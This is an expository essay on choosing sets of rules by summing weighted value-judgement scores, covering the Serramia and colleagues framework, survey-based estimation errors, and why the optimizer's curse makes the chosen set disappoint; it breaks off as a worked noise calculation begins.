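# Choosing rule sets from imperfect value estimates, and why the chosen set disappoints

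## Choosing a set of rules by a value score

Value-aligned norm selection is the problem of choosing, from a list of candidate rules, the set that best serves the values a society holds. The person choosing may be a legislator considering citizens' proposals or an engineer writing rules of conduct for a population of software agents. Either one scores how well each rule serves each value, adds up the scores, and uses a solver to find the set with the highest total. The scores rest on judgements about which actions are good or bad, and people get some of those judgements wrong, so the chosen set tends to be worth less than its total.

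The problem comes from research on multi-agent systems, where many independent programs share an environment and need common rules. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) is aimed at regulators who face more proposals than they can compare by hand. Madrid's participation portal alone hosted over two thousand proposals at the time. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) lets a rule support or damage a value by degrees, and measures how long a solver takes to find the best set of rules. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version, in which every score is derived from judgements about actions.

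### Rules, conflicts and redundancy

A rule, which the papers call a norm, consists of a condition and an instruction that obliges, permits or forbids one action whenever the condition holds. For example, if there is litter in front of you, you must clean it up. A rule set, or norm system, is any selection of rules from the list of candidates.

Some combinations of rules make no sense. Two rules conflict if they cannot both be in force, as with a permission to kick litter aside and a duty to clean up the same litter. A rule is redundant if a more general rule already covers it, as a duty to clean up all the litter in sight covers a duty to clean up the litter underfoot. In 2023 Serramia and colleagues allowed only "sound" rule sets, which contain no conflicting or redundant pairs. The 2018 paper also excluded pairs of interchangeable rules, such as registering every passenger's passport and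 having every passenger fill in a form with the same details. It also gave each rule a cost and required the total cost of the selected rules to stay within a budget.

### From judgements to a score

A value judgement is a number from −1 to 1, where positive means praiseworthy and negative means blameworthy. For each value, an action gets two judgements, *p* for performing it and *s* for skipping it. They cannot both be positive or both be negative, since an action that is good to do cannot also be good to leave undone by the same standard. Otherwise they are independent, which allows an action to be praiseworthy to perform without being blameworthy to skip. Giving to charity is good to do, but most people would not blame someone for skipping it, so *p* is high and *s* is zero.

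A promotion function turns the two judgements into a number for the rule. The linear one that Serramia and colleagues propose runs as follows:

- obliging the action promotes the value by (*p* − *s*) / 2
- permitting it promotes the value by *d* × (*p* − *s*) / 2
- forbidding it promotes the value by (*s* − *p*) / 2

Halving the difference keeps the result between −1 and 1, and a negative result means that the rule demotes the value. The policy maker picks the discount *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions don't affect the score, and at 1 they count as much as obligations. With a low discount, a permission that demotes the value also lowers the score less.

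Under the linear form, making an action like giving to charity compulsory always scores at least as well as permitting it. Serramia Amoros (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, objects that nobody expects such acts to be compulsory, and offers a second function. It multiplies the promotion of an obligation by −*s* whenever the action is good to do and not good to skip. An obligation to do something nobody would be blamed for skipping therefore promotes the value by zero.

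Each value is then given a weight, called relevance in the papers. The policy maker ranks the values, with ties allowed, and the weight of each rank is 1 plus the sum of the weights of all the ranks below it. The bottom rank gets 1, the next 2, then 4, then 8. With a strict ranking, if a rule fully promotes the top value and fully demotes every other one, its gain on the top value still exceeds its total loss on the others by exactly 1. With ten ranked values the top weight is 512, so an error in one judgement about the top value counts 512 times as much as the same error about the bottom one.

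Serramia and colleagues present the formula as an example and say that no universal one exists. In an application to European survey data, they used shares of respondents instead. In the 2018 version, the policy maker could leave two values unranked against each other, and the formula added a random number to each value's weight to prevent ties, so chance decided which of the two counted for more. The 2023 paper requires a complete ranking to avoid such arbitrary assumptions.

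The value score of a rule set Ω is then

score(Ω) = Σ (over rules *n* in Ω) Σ (over values *v*) weight(*v*) × promotion(*v*, *n*).

A set's value score is the sum of the scores of its rules, so enacting a duty to use litter bins together with a duty on the city to provide them would add nothing extra to the score.

### The litter example

Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with the public civility game, in which agents walk from one point to another and find litter in their way. The game has two values, and civility ranks above timeliness, so civility has weight 2 and timeliness has weight 1. There are three candidate rules, and the discount is 1. The second and third columns give the judgements for performing and for skipping the action.

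| Candidate rule | Civility: *p*, *s* | Timeliness: *p*, *s* | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Value score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean litter in the way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Must clean all litter seen | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 |

The permission to kick conflicts with both duties, and the wider duty makes the narrower one redundant, so at most one of the three rules can be enacted. The duty to clean litter in the way has the highest score, 0.3, compared with 0 for enacting nothing.

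That lead depends a good deal on choices made before any solver runs. If timeliness is ranked above civility, the same calculation gives the permission to kick a score of 1 and the duty to clean litter in the way a score of −0.6. If the values are ranked equally, no candidate scores higher than having no rules. With the original ranking but the thesis's second promotion function, the winning duty's score falls from 0.3 to −0.5, because skipping the cleaning was judged neutral for civility and the duty therefore loses all its credit for that value.

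### The integer programme

To hand the problem to a solver, give each candidate rule *i* a variable *x*ᵢ that equals 1 if the rule is in the set and 0 if it is out. Because the score is a sum, each rule's own score can serve as a fixed coefficient. The task is then a binary integer programme:

maximise Σᵢ score(*i*) × *x*ᵢ

subject to

- *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair of conflicting rules
- *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair in which one rule generalises the other
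- *x*ᵢ = 0 or 1 for every rule

With the litter rules numbered from the top of the table, the programme is to maximise 0.3*x*₁ + 0*x*₂ − *x*₃ subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≤ 1 and *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 1. The solution is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = *x*₃ = 0. A rule with a negative score is never chosen, because leaving it out raises the total and breaks no constraint.

The 2018 version has the same structure but a longer objective. The objective is a sum of three terms, each weighted by its priority: how many of the proposed rules the set represents (a general rule also represents the rules it covers), how little the set costs, and how well it supports the values.

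Choosing among three candidate rules needs no solver, but 500 candidates allow about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ selections before any constraint applies, and no known method avoids this kind of explosion in the worst case. Serramia and colleagues proved in 2018 that their problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every instance would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI breakthroughs the same day.

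The proof starts from the task of finding the largest group of points in a network with no line between any two of them, which has been known to be NP-hard since 1972. Each point becomes a rule, and each line becomes a conflict between two rules. Every rule represents only itself and costs 1, and the budget is large enough to cover all the rules. The best rule set then gives the largest group of points, so finding it is also NP-hard. This proof covers representation and cost but not values. Serramia Amoros extended it to the value score by giving every rule the same score, so that the best set is again the largest one without conflicts.

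NP-hardness describes the worst case, and typical cases turn out to be manageable. Solvers such as CPLEX can skip whole groups of selections after proving that none of them beats the best one found so far. Serramia and colleagues ran 27,000 artificial instances without values on a desktop processor. For the hardest kind, they report average maximum times of 1.6 seconds with 500 rules, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Adding values made little difference. When they linked rules to values at random, the median time for 5,000 rules rose from 199 to 227 seconds, and the medians for smaller lists barely changed. For comparison, 11 consultations on France's Parlement et Citoyens website had produced 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017.

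In the later thesis, most of the 10,000 test problems with 500 rules took under a second to solve. The difficulty peaked when about a tenth of all pairs of rules were related and most of those relations were conflicts. Problems with fewer relations were easier because there was little to check, as were problems with many more, because few sound sets were left to compare. At 5,000 rules, the easy problems took under 10 seconds and the medium ones under a minute, but the hard ones passed the one-hour limit once there were more than 3,000 rules. These running times aren't a problem for a city with a few hundred proposals, but they might be for someone who generates candidate rules by machine.

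### What the method takes as given

Everything so far assumes that the policy maker already has the judgements, the weights, the list of candidates and the relations between them. The limitations that Serramia and colleagues list include assuming a known value system, since finding out what a society values is still an open problem, and assuming a known list of candidates. They add that when rules emerge from people's behaviour and nobody enacts them, the method can only measure how well the rules fit the values.

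A solver finds the best set among the candidates it is given, so a mediocre list produces a mediocre result. The 2023 example, for instance, leaves out a ban on kicking litter aside. By the paper's own judgements, such a ban would promote civility by 1 and demote timeliness by 1, for a score of 1, more than three times the winner's. It would not conflict with the duty to clean, so the two together would score 1.3. The thesis works through a similar game with seven candidates, including a ban on throwing litter aside, and the best set combines that ban with a permission to carry litter to a bin. Rules already in force raise the same issue. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest either fixing them as constraints or adding them to the list of candidates.

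Serramia and colleagues also concede that the approach is "inherently utilitarian". It may be impossible to put a number on how good a rule is for a value, and there may be more to a rule than its effect on values. The thesis also objects that, under a sum, many mediocre rules can outscore a few excellent ones, so the mediocre group wins if the two conflict. It calls the need for numerical judgements a strong assumption and warns that turning qualitative preferences into numbers can introduce errors and biases. This is one reason its later chapters choose rules from rankings alone.

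### Satisfying rules or maximising values

A more basic worry is that rules may be the wrong kind of thing to score. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat values as quantities to maximise, which conduct can serve to different degrees, and rules as conditions that it either satisfies or violates when they apply. In their model, the agent picks the highest-value action from those the rules allow. *HAVA* (2025), a design for agents that learn by trial and error, has a similar order of priority. The agent may take only actions that the safety and legal rules permit, and these rules override social norms learned from data when the two conflict.

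On this view, a rule's only purpose is to set a boundary, and giving it a score that other rules can exceed defeats that purpose. In the thesis's litter game, for example, throwing litter aside counts as uncivil because it may hit somebody. Yet when timeliness is ranked first, the best rule set consists of a single *duty* to throw litter aside, with a score of 1.2. Protection from being hit was one term in a sum, and a larger term outweighed it.

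Someone still has to decide where the boundary runs. Sileno and Zurek point out that a badly drawn region may exclude conduct of high value, and that regulators have to keep assessing the rules. One way to do this is to compare rules by a value score before enacting them. Once enacted, the rules can bind as strictly as any others. The distinction also holds in the integer programme, where every chosen set must satisfy the ban on conflicting pairs, however high its score.

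So the objection counts against putting every rule into the sum, but not against scoring rules altogether. A policy maker who regards some protections as non-negotiable can fix the variables for those protections at 1 and let the solver choose the rest. Sileno and Zurek sketch another test, in which an obligation is strongly acceptable to someone only if the action meets that person's minimum on every value. Cleaning up litter in the way scores 0.8 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness, so it would fail this test for anyone whose minimum is zero on both, even though it wins on the weighted sum.

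The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers test moral reasoning in AI, argues that tests of which values somebody endorses are often mistaken for tests of how that person applies norms. A policy maker can make the same mistake. People who rate cleaning up litter as highly civil haven't said that they want it to be compulsory, but the promotion function treats their ratings as if they had.

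### When the judgements are estimates

In the litter example, the judgement on cleaning is given as 0.8. A real policy maker would have to estimate it, perhaps from a survey or a panel of experts, and a second panel would probably give a different number. An estimate is a figure worked out from limited evidence and used in place of the true judgement. Its error may include noise, which is the part that averages to zero when the estimation is repeated many times. If the panel had said 0.5 instead of 0.8, the winning duty would have scored 0, the same as having no rules.

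The solver is an exact optimiser, so if it runs to the end, it is guaranteed to find the allowed rule set with the highest *estimated* score. The guarantee does not cover the set's true value, which is the score it would get if every judgement and weight were free of error. The 2018 and 2021 experiments timed the solver on artificial inputs and had no true values to compare its choices with, so they cannot show how good those choices are. If the scores contain noise and the solver always picks the highest total, how much of that total is value and how much is luck?

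## Where value judgements come from and how they err

The role of luck in a winning score depends on how large the errors in the judgements are and whether they cancel out when the solver adds them up. We can't use the litter example to measure this, because its judgements are invented. Serramia and colleagues also worked through one case with real answers, from the 2017 wave of the European Values Study, which has surveyed Europeans about their values every nine years since 1981. The case is small enough to follow each number from the questionnaire to the recommended rule.

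### From a questionnaire to a rule

The case concerns two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. A country can permit or prohibit each action, which gives four candidate rules in two conflicting pairs. The two values are religion and permissiveness, and the three countries are Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic.

The weights come from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. Serramia and colleagues counted people who answered "important" or "very important" as religious. They assumed that religious people rank religion above permissiveness and that everyone else ranks permissiveness above religion. Each value's weight is the share of respondents assumed to prefer it. In the Czech Republic, 374 respondents were religious and 1,361 were not, so religion has a weight of 0.22 and permissiveness 0.78.

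The judgements come from two other survey questions. The adoption question asked how far people agree that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement). The formula (3 − *x*) / 2 converts an answer *x* to the scale from 1 to −1. The divorce question asked how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and its formula is (*x* − 5.5) / 4.5. The average among religious respondents served as the judgement for religion, and the average among the other respondents served as the judgement for permissiveness.

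No question covered skipping an action, so Serramia and colleagues assumed that skipping it is exactly as bad as performing it is good. If *p* is the judgement on performing an action and the discount for permissions is set at 1, permitting the action promotes a value by *p* and prohibiting it promotes the value by −*p*. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for religion and the second is for permissiveness.

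| Country | Weights | Judgements on adoption | Judgements on divorce | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Recommended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.44, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | 0.72, 0.28 | −0.64, −0.58 | −0.33, −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.22, 0.78 | −0.09, 0.12 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |

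The Czech score for permitting adoption, for example, is 0.22 × (−0.09) + 0.78 × 0.12 = 0.07. Prohibiting it scores −0.07.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough. Swedes and Czechs both put permissiveness first, but religious Swedes approve of adoption by same-sex couples and religious Czechs lean slightly against it. Religious Swedes even judge both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably than non-religious Albanians do. That last comparison is awkward for the method, because it means that "permissiveness" in Albania entails disapproval of divorce. The number seems to measure a group's opinion, which may differ from what the value implies.

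The weighting also adds less here than it seems to. When the weights are the groups' shares and the judgements are the groups' averages, the weighted sum is roughly the average answer of all respondents. The Czech 0.07 corresponds to an average of about 2.85 on the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. The two values drop out of the calculation, leaving something close to an opinion poll with two questions.

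### Three errors in the Czech score

A different sample of Czechs would have given a slightly different average, and this sampling noise is the easiest error to estimate. Serramia and colleagues report no margins of error, but the sample size gives a rough limit. Converted answers lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1. For a simple random sample of 1,735 people, the standard error (the typical gap between the sample and population averages) is then at most 1 / √1,735, or 0.024. The score of 0.07 is about three times that, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to have changed its sign. The noise is larger within smaller groups. For the 374 religious Czechs the limit is 0.052, which leaves the sign of their −0.09 average in some doubt, though that average has a weight of only 0.22 in the score.

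Other errors affect many rules at once. Errors in the weights do this, because the same two weights enter every score. If the religious share is *w*, permitting adoption scores 0.12 − 0.21*w* in the Czech Republic, which reaches zero only when *w* is 0.57. The survey would have to have missed most of the country's religious people for the score to fall that far. A shift in all the answers is more dangerous. People's wish to appear tolerant to an interviewer might raise every converted answer by 0.08, about a sixth of one step on the five-point scale. Without that increase, permitting divorce would still score 0.17, but permitting adoption would score −0.01.

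Errors that rules share add up to a larger total than independent errors of the same size. Suppose a set has 100 rules and each rule's score is off by about 0.05. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. If all the rules share the same error, the total is off by about 0.05 × 100 = 5.

The survey question is another source of error. The survey asked whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, but the method treats the answer as a judgement on letting them adopt. Somebody might think they are equally good parents and still oppose adoption on religious grounds, or think they are slightly worse parents and still prefer adoption to a children's home. This error is systematic, so asking another 10,000 Czechs would bring the sampling noise below 0.01 without reducing the mismatch. Nobody can tell from these data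 how big the error is, but an error of 0.08 in the wrong direction would change the Czech recommendation, whereas the Swedish one would stay the same even with an error of 0.5.

The divorce question has a similar problem, which may well have changed the result in Albania. The average Albanian answer was about 4.2, on a scale where only 1 means that divorce is never justifiable. Someone who answers 4 presumably thinks divorce is sometimes justifiable. The candidate rules cover only divorce *when justified*, so that person should not object to permitting it. But the conversion formula counts every answer below 5.5 as condemnation, and the method recommends that Albania prohibit justified divorce.

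### How weights magnify an error

Population shares are fairly even weights. The general method's ranking weights are less even, because they double from one rank to the next. With permissiveness ranked first, the Czech score for permitting adoption becomes 2 × 0.12 − 0.09 = 0.15. With religion ranked first, it becomes 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.06, and the recommendation changes to prohibition.

When the majority sets the ranking, the score also changes abruptly. If the religious share of Czechs rose from just under half to just over it, the score would drop from 0.15 to −0.06, although hardly anyone had changed their mind. If the shares were used as weights, the score would pass smoothly through 0.015.

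Swapping two values in the ranking changes a rule's score by the difference between their weights times the difference between the rule's effects on them. Under the doubling weights, swapping the top two of ten values changes the score 256 times as much as swapping the bottom two, if the rule's effects differ by the same amount in each pair.

The doubling also reduces how much noise cancels when judgements on several values are added up. Suppose that the rule's promotion of each value carries independent noise of the same typical size σ, and divide the score by the sum of the weights so that lists of different lengths are comparable. With ten equally weighted values, the noise in the result is σ / √10, or about 0.32σ. With doubling weights it is about 0.58σ, and adding more values never brings it much lower, because the top value always contributes at least three quarters of the variance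 (the square of the typical error). This result is derived from the formula, not from an experiment. It suggests that a policy maker with a limited survey budget should spend most of it on judgements about the top value, and on checking that it really is the top value.

### Reading values from choices and reasons

Ranking citizens' values correctly matters a great deal, and one study shows how hard it is. In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as leaving matters to the market or having residents generate their own energy, and 876 of them gave written reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used these data to estimate how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness,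 nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

The simplest method estimates each participant's values using only the points they gave to the options. It links each option to the values that people commonly mentioned in support of it, and credits those values with the option's points. But people had mentioned cost-effectiveness in support of all six options, so the method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose, and having more participants would not have helped.

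The other methods also use the written reasons, and give them priority when they conflict with the choices. To compare the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values each person ranked higher. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, the best combination of choices and reasons matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did almost as well as the combination.

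That is a large improvement, but the standard it was measured against is weak. The two evaluators were informed and read the same text, yet they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45%). Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.247. The pairs came from cases where the methods disagreed, so they were probably harder than average. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would be the most effective check.

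At scale, software has to detect the values in people's reasons, and this adds another error. The language model that Liscio and colleagues trained for this task reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 would mean no missed values and no false detections. Rankings based on its labels differed from those based on human labels by 1.88 on average, or about one reversed pair out of ten, on a scale where each reversed pair counts as 2 and a complete reversal of five values counts as 20. Rankings based on a person's choices differed much more from those based on the same person's reasons, by 8.0, or about four pairs.

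The rule-selection method needs judgements on particular actions as well as weights, and even a perfect ranking would supply only the weights. The labels in the Dutch data also record only the values that support an option, so they can't show that an option damages a value.

### Learning value systems from preferences

Newer work tries to learn both parts from preferences, without a numerical questionnaire. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

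A single set of weights for all the travellers reproduced 80.7% of their choices on average, where guessing would get half. It put practically all the weight on comfort and none on time or cost. Taken literally, this means that Swiss travellers don't care how long a journey takes or what it costs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the result comes from how they defined comfort. Their definition covered only pairs in which one route had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. Nothing fixed the meaning of comfort in the remaining 28%, so the model may have fitted the choices by adjusting what counted as comfortable. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that the weights are right, and a policy maker who used these weights to choose transport rules would ignore fares.

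Dividing the travellers into three groups raised the figure to 84.5% and gave more believable weights. About 262 people still cared mostly about comfort, while 88 put 70% of the weight on time and 38 put 89% on cost. Business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as among travellers overall, which is some independent support for the groups because trip purpose was not an input to the model.

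Many different reward functions (numerical scores for how good each outcome is) can explain the same behaviour, an old problem that Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They still work on learning from behaviour because value surveys need so much human supervision that they are hard to run on a large scale.

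Nobody knows the correct weights for real people, but researchers choose them in a simulation and can therefore measure the error directly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on simulated firefighters, who balance professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences, and simulated cars, which balance reaching a destination against safety and comfort. On comparisons held back from training, the method reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8% of the cars'. Agreement on single values ranged from 75% for comfort to 97% for professionalism.

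The results are weaker when the learned values are used to choose a policy, which is a complete plan of action. The best policies are those that cannot do better on one value without doing worse on another. In the firefighter simulation, which had two values and 15 agents, the model got about 97% of comparisons right, but only 47.1% of the learned sets of weights led to a policy that was among the best by the true values, though most of the others came close.

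### Whether a judgement has a true value

A value judgement can be wrong only if there is a true value to compare it with, and a sceptic can doubt that there is one. A table has a length whether or not anyone measures it, but if people give cleaning up litter a value of 0.8, it is hard to see what would make that wrong. Without a true value, a policy maker has no reason to expect the chosen rules to be worth less than their score. There are at least three answers to this objection, and none requires moral facts that are independent of what people think.

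One view is that the true value is the judgement a person would make after full reflection. Liscio and colleagues build on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values privacy treats effects on privacy as reasons when deciding what to do. A rating is then mistaken if the person misread the question or hastily overlooked reasons they accept. But reflection may create values as well as reveal them. Liscio and colleagues cite a model in which deliberation forms people's values. If that model is right, two discussions of the same rule could lead the same person to different "true" judgements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions. If so, the reasons people write down may be explanations they find afterwards.

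The population average is easier to define. It is the average answer if everyone were asked what they think of the action itself. By this standard, sampling noise, gaps in who takes part, and the use of the parenting question are all errors, but the population as a whole cannot be wrong. Even if most Czechs held a false belief about how adopted children fare, the judgement based on it would be correct by definition.

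An average may also represent hardly anyone. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Dutch consultation with a method that lets people form separate agreements and limits how far each person has to give way. In the version they preferred, the 876 participants formed eight groups. One group ranked becoming a major energy supplier for the whole country first, and another ranked it last. The same approach divided the 36 countries in the European survey into two blocs. The agreed judgements on adoption were negative for both values in one bloc (−0.62 and −0.38) and positive for both in the other (0.11 and 0.32). A Europe-wide average could still be calculated, but using it as the true value means deciding that one bloc should be outvoted.

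The third answer is that the true value is the number the policy maker would settle on with all the time, evidence and expert help that could make a difference. This definition allows for the most kinds of error, including false beliefs about adopted children, badly chosen weights, and a formula that treats a permission as a duty. A sceptic has to accept only that more work would change the number. However, nobody can ever observe the final number, and two policy makers with different commitments might reach different ones, so the true value depends on whose analysis it is.

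The choice between these answers depends on what the judgements are for. A city that wants its rules to reflect residents' present opinions can use the population average, while a hospital ethics board would probably want to correct for false beliefs as well. Even for a sceptic who rejects all three answers, rules stay in force for years, and people asked again next month will give somewhat different numbers. The average over many repeated surveys can therefore also serve as a target, and noise is the amount by which a single survey misses it. But this target gives no grounds for calling the parenting question the wrong question, because asking it again every month would never reveal the mistake.

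## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if every rule's estimate is right on average over many surveys, the estimate for the winning rule will tend to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. A rule can win because it is good or because the panel happened to overrate it, so overrated rules are more common among winners than among all candidates. Similarly, in a class of equally able students, the best grade mostly goes to someone who had a good day.

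Post-decision disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. Smith and Winkler take the true value to be the result of an analysis with unlimited resources, though their proof requires only that the true value be fixed. The outcome a city sees from its litter rule also depends on chance, so the disappointment shows up only as an average over many decisions.

The idea is older than the name "optimizer's curse". *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on companies' revenue estimates for investment projects. Companies reject projects with low estimates, so the estimates for the projects they adopt look too optimistic afterwards. Harrison and March introduced the term "postdecision surprise" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler later used it too.

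### The proof

Let *V* stand for an estimate and *v* for a true value. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out at the true value if the analyst repeated the whole study many times. Call the chosen option *c*, which has the highest estimate, and the truly best option *b*, which has the highest true value. They may be the same option. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in this form, consists of two inequalities:

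*V*(*c*) − *v*(*c*) ≥ *V*(*c*) − *v*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*b*) − *v*(*b*)

The first inequality holds because *b* is at least as good as *c*, and the second because *c*'s estimate is at least as high as *b*'s. The right-hand side averages to zero because *b*'s estimate is unbiased and which option counts as *b* depends only on the true values. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average is zero or more. The average is above zero if there is any chance that another option's estimate will exceed *b*'s.

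The proof doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, independent or equally large. In rule selection, the options are whole rule sets, and their scores are unbiased if the judgements are unbiased, the weights are correct and the promotion function is linear. The second promotion function in Serramia Amoros's thesis multiplies judgements together, so it can turn unbiased judgements into biased scores even before a solver selects a rule set.

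### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler start with options that are all equally good and whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The option with the highest estimate is then the one whose error is highest, and the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. If ten equally good rules have scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the winner's score will on average be about 0.46 too high.

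Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which mathematically models hiring panels, peer review and similar procedures, gives a formula for options that differ. The average disappointment is the figure for equal options multiplied by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations of the error if they are equally good, 1.09 if half the variation is real, and 0.49 if nine tenths is.

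Smith and Winkler also calculated the disappointment for three options whose true values are equally spaced, but the figures they printed in 2006 are wrong. In a 2007 correction, they traced the mistake to their simulation. The table gives some of the old and new figures, with separation and disappointment both in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Separation between neighbouring options | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
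|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment still shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the printed figures suggested. At a separation of 1.0, a policy maker who relied on the 2006 table would have subtracted 0.22 from the winner's estimate instead of the correct 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes of December 2019 still reproduce the uncorrected table.

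### Disappointment and regret

A disappointing choice may still have been the best one on the list. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one, so it is never negative. When all the options are equally good, disappointment is at its largest, but regret is zero because no other choice would have been better. Ben-Haim uses "regret" for what Smith and Winkler call disappointment.

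The middle term of the proof connects the two. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product on randomly chosen customers and then adopt the version that did best. They distinguish two kinds of winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. The selective winner's curse compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, *V*(*c*) − *v*(*c*), and is the same thing as disappointment. The global winner's curse compares the winner's estimate with the true value of the best option, *V*(*c*) − *v*(*b*). Subtracting one from the other leaves *v*(*b*) − *v*(*c*), so

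selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

The two duties in the litter example show how these quantities can differ. By the stated judgements, the narrow duty to clean up litter in one's way has a true value of 0.3, and the wide duty to clean up all litter in sight has a true value of 0. Each row below shows a different hypothetical pair of noisy estimates.

| Estimate for the narrow duty | Estimate for the wide duty | Chosen duty | Selective curse (disappointment) | Global curse | Regret |
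|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Narrow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | Wide | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| −0.3 | −0.1 | Wide | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the city picks the right duty but is disappointed with the result. In the last, it picks the wrong duty and does better than it expected, because it had estimated that the wide duty would do slight damage and the duty turns out to be harmless. If the city only compared its forecasts with its results, it would count the first decision as a failure and the last as a success.

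Each of the three matters for a different purpose. A policy maker who must tell the council what the new rule will achieve needs to know the selective curse. One who wants to know how good the best rule on the list could be, perhaps to decide whether to extend the list, needs to know the global curse. For residents who have to live under the rule, the loss that matters is regret. Berman and colleagues found in simulations that no single correction works best for all three purposes.

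*Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), a paper on redesigning organisations, also gives a worst-case limit on regret. If no estimate is off by more than ε and the solver's choice has an estimate within δ of the highest, the regret is at most 2ε + δ. In the worst case, the best option is underrated by ε and the chosen one is overrated by ε. An exact optimiser makes δ zero but does not reduce ε. The two litter duties are 0.3 apart, so they can't change places unless at least one of the scores is off by 0.15 or more. But ε has to cover every option, including untried rules, so it can't be worked out from the estimates' average accuracy.

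### Bias in a single estimate

This disappointment arises even when none of the individual estimates is biased. If the city had decided in advance to score only the narrow duty, its estimate would be too high about as often as too low. The overestimate comes from picking the option with the highest estimate, so an auditor who checked each estimate separately before the choice would find nothing wrong.

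Systematic error can also increase or reduce the disappointment. If a badly worded question adds 0.1 to the score of both duties, the average disappointment rises by 0.1, but regret stays the same because the ranking doesn't change. If it adds 0.1 to the wide duty alone, the city also makes the wrong choice more often. A panel that consistently underrates every rule can hide the optimiser's curse altogether, so chosen rules turning out better than estimated doesn't prove that selection had no effect.

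### Two duties with noisy judgements

This calculation estimates how often a city would choose the wrong litter duty if it had to enact one of the two. It assumes that every judgement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A panel of nine people would produce roughly this much noise if their individual judgements had a standard deviation of 0.6. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the limits of the scale, so a judgement whose true value is 1 may come out as 1.2. The weights stay at 2 for civility and 1 for timeliness.

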